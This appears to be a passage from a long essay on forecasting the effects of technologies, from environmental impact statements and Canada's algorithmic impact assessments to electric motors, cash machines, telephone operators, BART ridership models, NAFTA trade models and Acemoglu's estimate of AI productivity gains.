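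The statute still requires agencies to describe the reasonably foreseeable environmental effects of the project itself, along with alternatives. Those effects can occur later or elsewhere, as when runoff kills fish many miles downstream. Added traffic on a widened highway comes from using the project itself, so a highway agency probably still has to predict it, but the agency can leave out the suburb that grows at the next exit. State laws may require more, and California's environmental act still requires agencies to discuss growth.

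The limits of the board's authority were central to the decision. The court reaffirmed a 2004 ruling, which Perkins Coie summarizes in *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, that an agency need not analyse effects it has no authority to prevent. Three justices reached the same result on this ground alone, because the board could not lawfully reject the railway over what its customers might do with the oil. The argument is reasonable for any single agency, but other authorities regulate the wells and the refineries. If each studies only its own part, none has to estimate how much more oil will be extracted because of the railway.

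The defence of narrow system cards on the ground that developers don't control hiring has the same weakness.

### Delay and scrutiny

The Council on Environmental Quality said in *Implementation of Procedural Provisions* (1978) that it wanted less paperwork, fewer delays and better decisions. It did not achieve the first two aims. When it reviewed environmental impact statements from the 2010s, it found that they took four and a half years on average and that a typical final version was several hundred pages long.

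Critics argue that agencies write such long statements because they fear lawsuits, and that opponents use the procedure to wear down developers they can't defeat on the merits. The process also delays wind farms, power lines and railways that would help the environment. WilmerHale, in *Supreme Court Decision in Seven County Advances Permitting Reform*, describes a shared view in both parties that the federal permitting process needs repair. In 2023, Congress generally limited statements to two years and 150 pages, with more allowed for complex cases.

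Defenders reply that fewer than one in a hundred federal actions need a full statement. Most go through a short review or fall into a category that agencies have exempted. Projects also wait for money, land and other permits while a statement is being prepared, so the statement does not cause all of the delay. Culhane, whose audit had shown how vague the forecasts were, still thought the process worthwhile because it opened agencies' decisions to outside scrutiny. He thought this benefit depended little on how many numbers a statement contained.

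Long environmental impact statements have done little to forecast adaptation. The most useful prediction about a new highway needs one elasticity and a page of arithmetic, while the statements in Culhane's audit averaged 38 forecasts each, most of them without a number. Agencies wrote the statements to withstand lawsuits, and a vague forecast is safer in court than a precise one that turns out wrong. Expert opinion has not been a very good substitute for the missing numbers. *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* found that professional judgement overwhelmingly determined which impacts counted as significant, with little explanation of the reasoning.

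Scrutiny also depends on someone having a reason to look. The city of Davis knew about the planned interchange, had a stake in the surrounding farmland, and could go to court. Without such opponents, agencies might have written shorter statements, but they would also have had less reason to take induced growth seriously.

### Canada's algorithmic impact assessments

Several governments have borrowed the idea for software through algorithmic impact assessments, in which an organization describes the likely effects of an automated system before using it. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, one of the oldest national schemes, took effect in April 2019. It applies to federal departments that use software to make, or help officials make, administrative decisions about people. It covers simple rule-based software as well as AI, but not private companies or national security systems.

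A department answers roughly a hundred questions about the system, its data, the decision, the people it affects and the safeguards. The answers produce a score that places the system in one of four levels, from level I, where the effects are minor and easy to reverse, to level IV, where they are severe and permanent. Higher levels bring stricter duties, such as outside review and fuller explanations to the people affected. At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision. The department must publish the results and monitor the system once it is running.

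Level III begins just above 50% of the maximum impact score. If a department earns at least 80% of the available points for the safeguards it promises, the scheme reduces the system's impact score by 15%. A system that scores 55% before the reduction therefore drops to level II, where software can make the final decision. The safeguards may well justify the lower level, but the department has assessed them itself.

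Canada's immigration department has published an assessment of a system that sorts visitor visa applications. The software identifies routine applications and can find the applicant eligible, while officers handle the rest and make any refusals. The assessment covers fairness, privacy and the possibility of appeal, which are first-order effects on applicants.

Faster visa processing could attract more applications, as a wider road attracts more traffic. If the wait falls from eight weeks to four, some people may apply who otherwise wouldn't have, and the wait would rise partway back. Immigration consultants may also learn what a routine application looks like and write theirs to match. The questionnaire doesn't require a forecast of either response. But the department could make one, because it knows how many people applied when waiting times changed in the past, and it could check the forecast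 within a year.

There is little evidence on whether the scheme works. In 2024, Joanna Redden of Western University in Ontario published a register of about 300 automated tools that public bodies in Canada had used or tried, nearly all federal. The government's website had 18 assessments at the time. Some of the tools did not need one, because they predated the directive, never went into service or made no decisions about people. Even so, the gap is large, and the public can't use the scheme to learn about systems that are missing from it. No audit like Culhane's seems to have compared the published assessments with what happened afterwards.

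### Models without a place or an approving agency

Canada's scheme resembles an environmental impact statement because it covers a department's decision to use a particular system for a particular purpose. A general-purpose model isn't tied to one use or place. Highway planners know which towns lie along the route and can count the cars before and after the road opens. A model's developer, however, sells it simultaneously to law firms, schools and laboratories in dozens of countries, and each adapts differently.

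In the United States, no agency has to approve a model's release, so an impact statement would have no agency decision to inform. A developer could write one voluntarily, but it would be judging its own product, and no one, including the graduates who miss out on jobs, would have standing to challenge the forecast, as the city of Davis had.

Comparing a release with the option of doing nothing causes a further problem. If a highway isn't built, the farmland stays much as it is, but if one company doesn't release its model, customers buy a rival's. Each developer could therefore honestly predict that its own release will have almost no effect on employment, even if the models together have a large one. The 1978 environmental regulations addressed this problem by requiring agencies to consider cumulative effects, which can be large even when each project adds little. Agencies also write programme-wide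 statements, such as a 2012 study of solar power on public land in six western states. A government could write a similar statement about the use of AI across its benefits offices, without having to separate the effects of each model.

Authorities that control one part of the adaptation are even better placed. Suppose a court system is deciding whether to accept small claims that people draft with AI. It covers a defined territory, can set conditions, and records how many claims people file. If it receives 50,000 claims a year and has enough judges for 55,000, an increase of more than 10% will lengthen the queue. Its officials could check how filings changed when the court cut its fees or put its forms online, and publish a range of expected filings for the next two years. They could also decide in advance how many claims would lead them to hire more judges.

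## Electric motors, telephones and cash machines in retrospect

Electric motors, telephones and cash machines are old enough for economists and historians to compare what people expected of them with what happened. Engineers could measure what each machine did almost as soon as they had built one, but the wider effects took decades to appear. With cash machines, the trend in bank teller jobs changed direction during those decades.

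### Electric motors in factories

In a typical factory of 1880, a steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes three drawbacks of this system: the shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, one breakdown could stop a whole factory, and machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order in which the work was done.

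American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. At first they replaced the steam engine with a large motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. In the 1890s some factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, an arrangement called group drive. This typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. But fuel made up at most about 3% of the cost of a product, so group drive saved less than 1% of total costs.

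The larger gains came from unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. Without the shafts, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and move materials with overhead cranes, and builders could use lighter roofs. The Government Printing Office added forty presses without enlarging its building. In 1901 Professor F. B. Crocker of Columbia University summarized manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. These estimates came from enthusiasts, but the gains they reported were far larger than any saving on coal.

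Devine's figures show how long it took for such gains to reach the national statistics:

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | About 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 12% in the decade to 1919 and by 72% in the next. The economist Paul David made this delay in electricity's effect on productivity famous in his 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer". Pethokoukis (2023) quotes it at length in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. David pointed out that in 1900, some twenty years after Edison's lamp, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting. He blamed the delay in factories largely on old buildings, which were unprofitable to scrap while they still worked.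 Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design the new kind of factory, one industry at a time.

Motors don't explain the whole surge. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, point to several other changes around the same time. Regional utilities built large power stations, and the real price of electricity fell. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and Congress then restricted it. After 1920, industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher relative to prices than ten years earlier, so employers had more reason to economize on labour and hire carefully. Strong investment in the 1920s also gave firms the chance to build new plants. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, but either cheap power or expensive labour could explain that. Better evidence for the motors is that output per unit of capital rose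 most in the industries that electrified most.

Engineers had foreseen much of this. By 1904 most observers expected individual motors to eventually drive nearly all large machine tools, and one engineer, G. S. Dunn, was confident that even very small machines would "soon" have them. Yet group drive still had vigorous defenders in 1926. To predict when productivity would surge, Dunn would have had to foresee a world war, a change in immigration law and the reorganization of the electricity industry.

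### The productivity J-curve

Some delays of this kind may be partly errors of measurement. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) studies general-purpose technologies, which have uses across much of the economy. To benefit from one, a company has to retrain its staff and redesign its procedures. Statisticians count the hours employees spend on this but mostly miss the value of the new skills and procedures, since nobody sells them. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low at first. Later, this largely uncounted investment helps the company produce more goods, and measured growth is too high.

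Suppose a company's 100 employees produce goods worth $10 million a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and redesign the company's work around a new tool. They return to their old jobs in the third year, and output reaches $11.5 million.

| | Goods produced | Measured productivity | Value of the redesign | Corrected productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10 million | 100 | None | 100 |
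| Years 1 and 2 | $9 million a year | 90 | $1 million a year | 100 |
| Year 3 | $11.5 million | 115 | None | 110 |

In the corrected figures, the redesign is worth the output the ten employees gave up. The year 3 figure also excludes $0.5 million of output as the return on that $2 million investment, as it would for a machine, which leaves $11 million. Measured productivity rises by 28% between the second and third years, while the true gain is 10%.

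A failed redesign looks exactly the same as a successful one in the first two years. If the ten employees achieved nothing, the fall to 90 was real. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore infer companies' hidden investment from share prices, which means relying on investors' expectations. With a correction for computer hardware and software, American productivity was 15.9% above the official figure at the end of 2017. An earlier version, *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018), put the gap at 11.3% for the end of 2004. It also found that AI's effect on the statistics was small but growing.

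The J-curve explains less about electric motors, because correcting the accounts would not change how little they were used. In 1909 they still supplied only a quarter of the power for factory machinery.

### Cash machines and bank tellers

Chemical Bank installed a cash machine at a branch in Rockville Centre, New York, in September 1969. Paying out money was a large part of a teller's job, so it was natural to forecast that banks would need fewer tellers. The Georgia researchers whom the Office of Technology Assessment criticized reasoned in much the same way when they forecast fewer clerical jobs in banking.

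The economist James Bessen later gathered the figures from scattered sources. His March 2015 article, *Toil and Technology*, showed that the number of bank tellers had held steady or even risen slightly, as Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) reports. Between 1985 and 2002, the number of cash machines in the United States rose from 60,000 to 352,000 and the number of tellers from 500,000 to 527,000, according to Econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015). Bessen argued that the machines cut the number of tellers in an average urban branch from about 21 to about 13 (quoted in Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox*), which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Tellers also spent less of their time handling cash and more of it selling the bank's services.

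Econlife goes too far in concluding that the cash machine "increased the number of bank tellers". The number of tellers rose by 5% while total American employment grew by about a third, so tellers became a smaller part of the workforce. Banks also had other reasons to open branches. Many states relaxed long-standing restrictions on branching in the 1970s and 1980s, and a 1994 federal law let banks open branches across state lines.

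Bessen put the growth in urban branches at about 43%. By his figures, a city that started with 100 branches and 21 tellers in each would go from 2,100 tellers to 1,859, with 13 tellers in each of 143 branches. If banks would have opened all 43 new branches without cash machines, they would have needed 3,003 tellers, so the machines removed 1,144 jobs. If banks opened all 43 only because the machines made branches cheaper, the machines removed 241 jobs. To add jobs, the machines would have had to cause at least 62 new branches to open. That would have required demand for branches to respond to lower costs about as strongly as demand for contracts did in the most favourable rows of the earlier example.

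Teller numbers kept growing after 2002, reaching about 600,000 in 2007, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' surveys of employers. By 2023 they had fallen to about 350,000. Customers had started to pay bills and deposit cheques on their phones, helped by a 2003 law that let banks process images of cheques. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* counted slightly more branches in 2017 than in 2007, even though teller jobs had been falling for years. Then, in 2020, the pandemic pushed more customers to digital banking, and banks closed a record 3,324 branches, according to S&P Global.

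An assessor in 1985 would probably have predicted a fall in teller jobs. One in 2005 would have reported a rise, and one today would find about 30% fewer tellers than in 1985. The 1985 forecast now looks right, but mostly because of smartphones, which nobody testing a cash machine could have taken into account. The 2005 report would have been accurate but a poor guide for a school leaver thinking of becoming a teller.

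### What people expected of the telephone

Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the telephone to study forecasting. He and his students searched the writings of inventors, telephone executives, journalists and scholars for predictions about the telephone's social effects made between its invention in 1876 and the Second World War. They sorted the predictions by subject, compared each with what had happened by the 1970s, and examined how the forecasters had reached them. Pool published the results in *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983). The researchers relied on their own judgement to score the predictions, as many had neither a number nor a date.

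Elon University lists some of the predictions in the book, including that the telephone would help democracy, change how armies fight, let people move out of cities, take business from the postal service and bring world peace. The telephone did change warfare, and it helped people move to the suburbs, though cars probably mattered more. It did not bring world peace. The postal service carried more and more letters for most of the twentieth century, even as almost every household got a telephone.

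Some technologies had opposing effects. Pool argued that the telephone encouraged both suburbs, because a company no longer needed its office beside its factory, and skyscrapers, because without it messengers would have filled a tall building's lifts. Someone who asked whether the telephone would concentrate cities or spread them out could have found good evidence for either.

The best forecasts came from people who understood both the technology and the business. In 1878, the year the first telephone exchange opened, Alexander Graham Bell wrote to investors describing wires that would run from homes, shops and factories to a central office, where an operator could connect any two of them. He expected further wires to join the offices of different cities. Bell had worked out both what the equipment could do and what customers would pay for. The predictions that the telephone would defeat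 crime came from journalists and reformers, not from policing experts or the telephone's developers. Historians and social scientists offered few significant forecasts.

Knowledge of the technology and the trade did not always help. In late 1876, William Orton, who ran the telegraph company Western Union, turned down an offer to buy Bell's patents for $100,000, according to American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight*. Purple Motes' *Underestimating intelligence at network edges* (2010) gives the example of Thomas Lockwood, an engineer in Bell's company, who thought telephone customers lacked the discipline and skill to dial numbers themselves. Both men knew the existing system thoroughly and may have relied too much on its established practices.

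Bell also had the advantage of partly forecasting his own plans, since his company went on to build the network he had described. Forecasters don't have that advantage with effects that depend on other people's decisions, such as where families choose to live.

### The replacement of telephone operators

Lockwood's customers did learn to dial, and this put operators out of work. In 1920, about 2% of employed American women were operators, as were 4% of those who were young, white and American-born. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied what happened as AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones, replaced operators with mechanical switches.

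The switches arrived one city at a time, so Feigenbaum and Gross could compare cities that had them with cities that did not. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed to dial telephones in 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not do so until 1939. The researchers used newspapers and company records to date the change in 261 cities of up to 100,000 people, and compared those cities with more than 2,500 others that still had no dial service in 1940. To follow individual operators through marriages and changes of name, they matched census records to family trees that genealogists had put online.

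The number of women aged 16 to 25 working as telephone operators fell by 50% to 80% as soon as a city switched. Ten years later, those who had been operators before the switch were 8 percentage points less likely to be in the job than they would otherwise have been, a drop of about a third. Those over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Those of any age who still worked were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paid occupation.

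Younger women who entered the labour market later did much better. Their employment rate did not fall, because more of them became typists, secretaries or waitresses. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries locally before. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. They found no sign that wages fell much, though wage data for the period are thin. The recovery was weaker in cities that depended on manufacturing and where the Great Depression had reduced demand.

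The direct job losses were fairly easy to forecast. In the 1910s AT&T's engineers projected that the new equipment would cut the number of operators in large cities by up to 80%, close to the upper end of what Feigenbaum and Gross later found for young operators in smaller cities. A telephone company needed two or three years to prepare an exchange for the changeover, so it knew roughly which women would lose their jobs and when. Some companies asked local businesses to help the women find work. The Women's Bureau of the Department of Labor surveyed 78 displaced operators and found that 51 had jobs a year later, 18 of them with the telephone company, but many had been unemployed in between and earned less than before.

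Predicting where the next group of school leavers would work would have been much harder, because many of the jobs did not yet exist in their cities. Those jobs were not permanent either, and the number of secretaries, for example, later fell.

### Whether these cases are typical

Writers retell the story of the cash machine because it is surprising. If technologies usually do what people expect and only the exceptions become famous, these three cases will make adaptation look less predictable than it is. They cannot show how often a trend reverses. Culhane's random sample of environmental forecasts is a better guide to error rates, although it covers dams and highways rather than new machines.

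The objection applies less to the telephone. Feigenbaum and Gross chose operators because the job was large and its automation was sudden and easy to date, and they compared nearly every American city of suitable size. Pool collected both good and bad forecasts. But he chose a successful invention, and a similar study of the video telephones AT&T tried to sell in the 1970s would probably have found more optimists who were wrong.

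David published his comparison of computers with electric motors in 1990, when economists could not understand why computers had done so little for productivity. American productivity growth picked up about five years later. It slowed again after about 2005, whereas David and Wright trace the growth of the 1920s into an era that lasted until the 1970s. The comparison correctly suggested that growth would rise, but it was a poor guide to how long the boom would last. David later offered further evidence, in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, against some economists' argument that electricity and computers had little in common.

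### Whether AI spreads too fast for the comparison

Motors did not provide half of the power for machinery until about 36 years after their first use in a factory. Dial telephones did not reach the whole Bell system until 1978, almost 60 years after AT&T began to adopt them. AI has spread much faster. Nearly half of the scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey used it every day in 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's release. An office can start using a model without a new building, so David's main reason for the delay applies much less to a law firm than to a textile mill.

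Quick adoption does not guarantee quick reorganization, though. A mill could replace its steam engine with a motor and change nothing else, and an office can give everyone a chatbot and keep the same job descriptions. Where AI depends on physical equipment, as in the laboratories with growing backlogs, old buildings can still slow reorganization. But AI may also speed it up, by helping managers redesign procedures or by doing more of the work without them. None of the older machines could do that, so the time they took is a poor guide to how long AI will take.

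Careers change more slowly than software. A telephone exchange switched to dial service in a few minutes, but Feigenbaum and Gross had to look ten years ahead to see how the switch affected the operators. A drafter who loses her job at 45 has about twenty working years left, however quickly her firm adopted an AI model.

Faster adoption could also make the adjustment harder. Because dial service reached one city at a time, a displaced operator could move to a place that still used switchboards, and Feigenbaum and Gross found that some moved away. The change to dial also removed only about 2% of young women's jobs in a city. A new AI model reaches every city on the same day and can do parts of many occupations at once, so a displaced worker may find that employers in neighbouring towns and related occupations have just adopted it too.

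## Forecasts for a railway, a trade agreement and AI

If older machines are a poor guide to how long AI will take, a formal model might do better. Economists specify how people respond to prices, travel times or tariffs, estimate the strength of each response from data, and use the model to calculate what people will do under new conditions. Some of these forecasts are old enough to check, including the best-known success, for a railway in the San Francisco area, and a well-documented failure, for the North American Free Trade Agreement.

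### How many commuters would take the train

In the early 1970s, officials expected the new Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) to carry about 15% of trips to work. McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, recalls that they based this forecast loosely on a gravity model, with some boosterism added. A gravity model divides a region into zones and predicts more travel between two zones when they are larger or the travel time between them is shorter. Such a model is hard to apply to a kind of transport that the zones have never had.

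Daniel McFadden, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, modelled individual commuters instead. His team surveyed workers before the trains ran and returned to them in 1975, when BART was in service. In his model, each way of getting to work has a score *V* for each person, and the probability that the person chooses option *i* is

*P*(*i*) = exp(*V*ᵢ) / [exp(*V*₁) + exp(*V*₂) + … + exp(*V*ₖ)],

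where *k* is the number of options. The score adds up features such as cost, minutes on board and minutes on foot, each multiplied by a weight. The researchers choose the weights that make the choices in the survey most probable.

*A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models* (Train, 1977) gives the weights for 771 workers who drove alone, shared a car, walked to a bus or drove to one. Each minute of walking in a day's round trip lowers the score, *V*, by 0.0689. Ten extra minutes of walking therefore multiply exp(*V*) by about 0.5, and ten extra minutes on a bus multiply it by 0.77.

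Suppose exp(*V*) is 6 for a worker's car and 2 for the bus. The probability that the worker drives is then 75%. If a railway opens and exp(*V*) for the train is 2, the probabilities become 60% for the car, 20% for the bus and 20% for the train. If the walk to the station is five minutes longer each way, exp(*V*) for the train falls to 1 and the probability of taking it falls to 11%.

Nobody in the first survey had taken a BART train. The model could still predict how many people would take one by treating the train as a combination of minutes, cents and transfers, whose weights the researchers had learned from cars and buses. The model assumes that adding an option never changes the ratio between the probabilities of choosing the others. In the example, the worker is three times as likely to drive as to take the bus, with or without the railway. If trains mostly attract people who used to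 take the bus, the model will predict too much use of public transport overall.

According to McFadden, the model predicted that BART would carry 6.3% of work trips, and in 1975 it carried 6.2%.

### The commuters who didn't walk to the station

Only one of the two comparisons in Train's paper is that close. The table shows his figures, summed for each means of transport, as percentages of work trips.

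| | Predicted, all options | Actual | Predicted, without walking to BART | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2 | 59.5 | 55.8 | 59.9 |
| Shared car | 21.0 | 21.6 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| Bus | 13.6 | 12.1 | 14.9 | 12.2 |
| BART | 12.3 | 6.8 | 6.3 | 6.2 |

With every option included, the model predicted almost twice as many BART passengers as there were. The error came from overestimating how many people would walk to the station. The model predicted that 7.5% of commuters would, but only four people in the survey (0.6%) did. Train then removed those four people from the sample and the option of walking to the station from the model, and recalculated the shares. The results are in the last two columns, and all eight numbers match those McFadden published in 2002.

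The famous comparison therefore leaves out the option the model predicted least accurately, and nobody could have known to leave it out before the line opened. The full prediction was still closer than the official 15%, though only slightly.

McFadden says his team was partly right for the wrong reasons. It overestimated people's willingness to walk to public transport, so it underestimated how many would reach BART by car or bus. In Train's full comparison, the second error offsets about a fifth of the first. The last two columns do not show further errors in the model's forecasts. It underestimated the share of people driving alone by 4.1 percentage points and overestimated the shares using buses by 2.7 points and shared cars by 1.2 points, which left its BART forecast almost exactly right.

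Train traced the errors to two probable causes. First, walking to BART seems to have had some drawback that data on bus passengers could not show. Second, the team had derived walking times for 1975 from a plan of the 1980 network, and when they removed bus lines that did not exist yet, they forgot to lengthen the walks to the remaining ones. The assumption about fixed ratios mattered less. The main model overpredicted public transport use by 37%, and two models without that assumption still overpredicted it by 35% and 22%.

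Luck must also have played a part. If four people were 0.6% of the sample, the sample contained about 635 commuters, and about 43 of them used BART. With so few passengers, chance alone could easily have moved the actual share by a percentage point or two.

The approach was still a clear improvement, and it spread to transport planning, marketing and finance. But railway forecasts did not generally improve. BART's managers had expected 258,500 riders in 1975 and got 131,400, according to ACCESS Magazine (2016), and few later forecasts for other cities came close to actual ridership, even though McFadden's models were freely available. In Don Pickrell's 1989 study of ten federally funded rail projects, forecasts exceeded actual ridership by 65% on average, according to Transfers Magazine (2019). The federal government had at first ranked projects by expected riders relative to cost, which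 gave cities that wanted the money a reason to forecast high ridership.

McFadden's model also took people's homes and workplaces as given. It predicted adoption, the second link in the chain from capability to economy, but not which families would move to the suburbs because of the trains. About thirty years after opening, BART carried 313,000 trips on a weekday. ACCESS Magazine attributes this ridership to a 34% rise in the district's population, new lines to distant suburbs and worse traffic jams. A model of how people choose to commute on a single morning could not have predicted any of these changes.

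### What the trade models missed

General-equilibrium models are meant to include such wider effects. They represent the households, industries and governments of one or more countries, and calculate the prices at which supply equals demand in every market. Economists adjust a model until it reproduces a past year's accounts, then change a tax or tariff and solve it again. In the early 1990s, governments relied on these models to predict what would happen when the United States, Canada and Mexico removed most tariffs on each other's goods under an agreement that took effect in 1994.

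Timothy Kehoe, an economist at the University of Minnesota who had worked on models of this type, later checked them. In *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models*, Kehoe (2003) concluded that three of the most prominent had "drastically underestimated" the effect on trade within North America. His update, *The Challenges of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reforms*, compared the predictions of Horacio Sobarzo's model with 20 years of data for 21 industries. For eight of those industries, the table shows the percentage change in Mexico's imports from the United States and Canada between 1989 and 2009, relative to Mexican GDP.

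| Industry | Sobarzo's prediction | Actual | Kehoe's later method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-electrical machinery | 20.7 | 115.8 | 76.9 |
| Iron and steel | 17.7 | 92.0 | 115.7 |
| Wood | 11.7 | 2.9 | 65.6 |
| Electrical machinery | 9.6 | 66.3 | 53.2 |
| Chemicals | −2.7 | 218.5 | 115.9 |
| Food | −5.0 | 128.8 | 94.7 |
| Petroleum | −6.8 | −71.2 | 68.1 |
| Tobacco | −11.6 | 575.5 | 340.5 |

The model ranked the industries no better than it predicted the amounts. It predicted the lowest growth for tobacco, which had the highest growth of the 21 industries. Across all of them, the correlation between predictions and outcomes was −0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

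Sobarzo's model failed largely because of how it treated goods that were barely traded. Models of this kind assume that the Mexican and American versions of a product are imperfect substitutes, and that demand for the import depends on the tariff and an elasticity. With a 10% tariff and an elasticity of 2, removing the tariff multiplies imports, relative to purchases of the local version, by 1.1², or 1.21. If local purchases hold steady, imports of $100 million become $121 million, but imports of $1,000 become only $1,210, and a product that nobody imports stays at zero.

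Trade actually grew most in products that had been little traded before. In 1989, about 1,300 of these products together made up a tenth of Canada's exports to Mexico, the same share as the six largest products. Kehoe and his co-authors therefore tried a much simpler method, which predicts more growth for industries with a larger share of little-traded products. The method uses no tariff data or theory, but its predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with the outcomes.

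Even a good prediction for an industry can hide large errors. For metal products, the simple method predicted 90.9% growth, and the actual figure was 94.8%. But Canadian exports of these products rose by about 2,700%, against a prediction of 238% (Kehoe, 2014, *The Challenge of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reform*). The prediction for the total was close because nearly all of the original trade was American.

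Kehoe devised the simple method after the results were known, so it needed a test on other agreements. In *Quantitative Trade Models*, Kehoe, Pujolas and Rossbach (2016) compared it with a general-equilibrium model that governments still use, on four later agreements involving the United States, Australia, Chile, China and New Zealand. The general-equilibrium model's predictions had an average correlation of zero with actual trade, compared with 0.49 for the simple method. The test did not fully reproduce a forecaster's position, because the researchers excluded American petroleum and Australian beef after learning that fracking and mad cow disease had distorted trade in them.

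Those exclusions show how hard attribution is here too. The models predicted the effects of the trade agreement alone, while the data from 1989 to 2009 also reflect a Mexican currency crisis and the growth of China. Kehoe gives an example from Spain, which introduced a value-added tax when it joined the European Community in 1986. The predictions of a model with only these policy changes had a correlation of −0.08 with the actual movements in consumer prices. When the researchers added that year's outside shocks, such as cheaper oil, the correlation rose to 0.94. For government revenue, the correlation was 0.99 with the policy changes alone. Revenue was easier to predict because the law sets the tax rates, while the price of transport depended heavily on oil.

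A model can also be wrong about industries and roughly right about the total. Kehoe and Kehoe's *Capturing NAFTA's Impact With Applied General Equilibrium Models* summarized predictions that the agreement would make Mexico better off by 2% to 5% of GDP, the United States by about 0.1%, and Canada hardly at all. Lorenzo Caliendo and Fernando Parro later estimated the gains from the tariff cuts at 1.3% for Mexico and 0.08% for the United States. Their figures also come from a model, so they are not an independent check. But they suggest that the earlier forecasts might have been fairly informative about national gains, even though they were misleading about the tobacco industry.

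In most of these models, workers can also move freely between industries. Research on Chinese imports has since undermined that assumption. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared 722 local labour markets in the United States and found that places whose factories competed most with China lost manufacturing jobs without gaining enough other jobs to replace them. Few residents moved away, and more of them claimed disability benefits. In 2021 the three economists found that employment in these places was still depressed in 2019, about nine years after the surge in imports had levelled off. A model that calculates only the final balance of supply and demand leaves out those years, which could be most of a 50-year-old worker's remaining time before retirement.

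### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas gave a general reason to distrust forecasts that assume past economic relationships will hold under new conditions. These relationships come from people's decisions, which depend on what people expect. When conditions change, the relationships may change too.

One of his main examples was the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Past data showed lower unemployment when inflation was high. But a government that accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment would succeed only temporarily, because workers and employers would come to expect the higher inflation and allow for it in wages.

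The same problem affected the trade models. Kehoe points to research by Kim Ruhl on the fixed costs of starting to export. Suppose a Canadian toolmaker must spend $1 million to find dealers in Mexico, and a fall in the price of its tools there would bring it $300,000 a year. If the fall comes from an exchange-rate swing that may last two years, the toolmaker would earn only $600,000, so it doesn't export. If the same fall comes from a permanent tariff cut, it would earn $3 million over ten years, so it starts exporting. An economist who measured the elasticity from exchange rates would therefore underestimate the response to the trade agreement.

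Lucas proposed modelling what lies beneath people's decisions, such as tastes and costs, hoping that these would stay the same. McFadden's weights on time and money are an example, but the commuters who didn't walk to the station show that such a model can still fail. Some relations do stay stable, however. American drivers filled new motorway lanes at about the same rate for decades.

For a law firm, the critique means that price elasticities estimated when lawyers drafted every contract may no longer hold. A client who can ask a model for a draft may respond quite differently to a lawyer's price. Studies of AI at work have a similar limit, because they measure the time a few employees save while customers and competitors behave as before.

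### Acemoglu's estimate for AI

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used such studies to make the most discussed low forecast of AI's economic effect. He estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by about 0.66% over ten years.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a version of a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978:

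gain in productivity ≈ share of output affected × average cost saving.

If a task accounts for 5% of the economy's costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.5% fewer resources. Moving resources to other uses adds very little to that saving, because in a competitive economy they were already about equally valuable in every use. This holds only for small changes and fairly competitive markets.

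Acemoglu calculated each of his two inputs from two other estimates. Exposure measures, which leave out whether anyone will adopt the technology, suggested that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the economy. A study of computer vision suggested that employers would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of that work within ten years, so the affected tasks would account for 4.6% of output. Studies of customer-support agents and professional writers suggested that AI cuts labour costs by an average of 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of the affected tasks, so their total cost would fall by about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%.

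Acemoglu thought even this might be too high. In an April 2024 draft, he argued that AI would learn some tasks less well because success depends on context and is hard to measure. Adjusting for this lowered the draft's main estimate from 0.71% to below 0.55%, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The post also warns against misreading the main estimate as extra growth of 0.71 percentage points each year, a rate its writer would find plausible. That would add up to more than 7% over a decade, about ten times Acemoglu's estimate.

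Because the formula only multiplies, doubling any input doubles the result. The table changes the inputs one at a time and then together.

| Inputs | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 0.66% |
| AI affects 40% of work, not 20% | 1.3% |
| Use is profitable for half of that work, not 23% | 1.4% |
| Use is profitable for all of it | 2.9% |
| AI cuts labour costs by 50%, not 27% | 1.2% |
| 40% of work, half of it profitable, 50% cut in labour costs | 5.3% |

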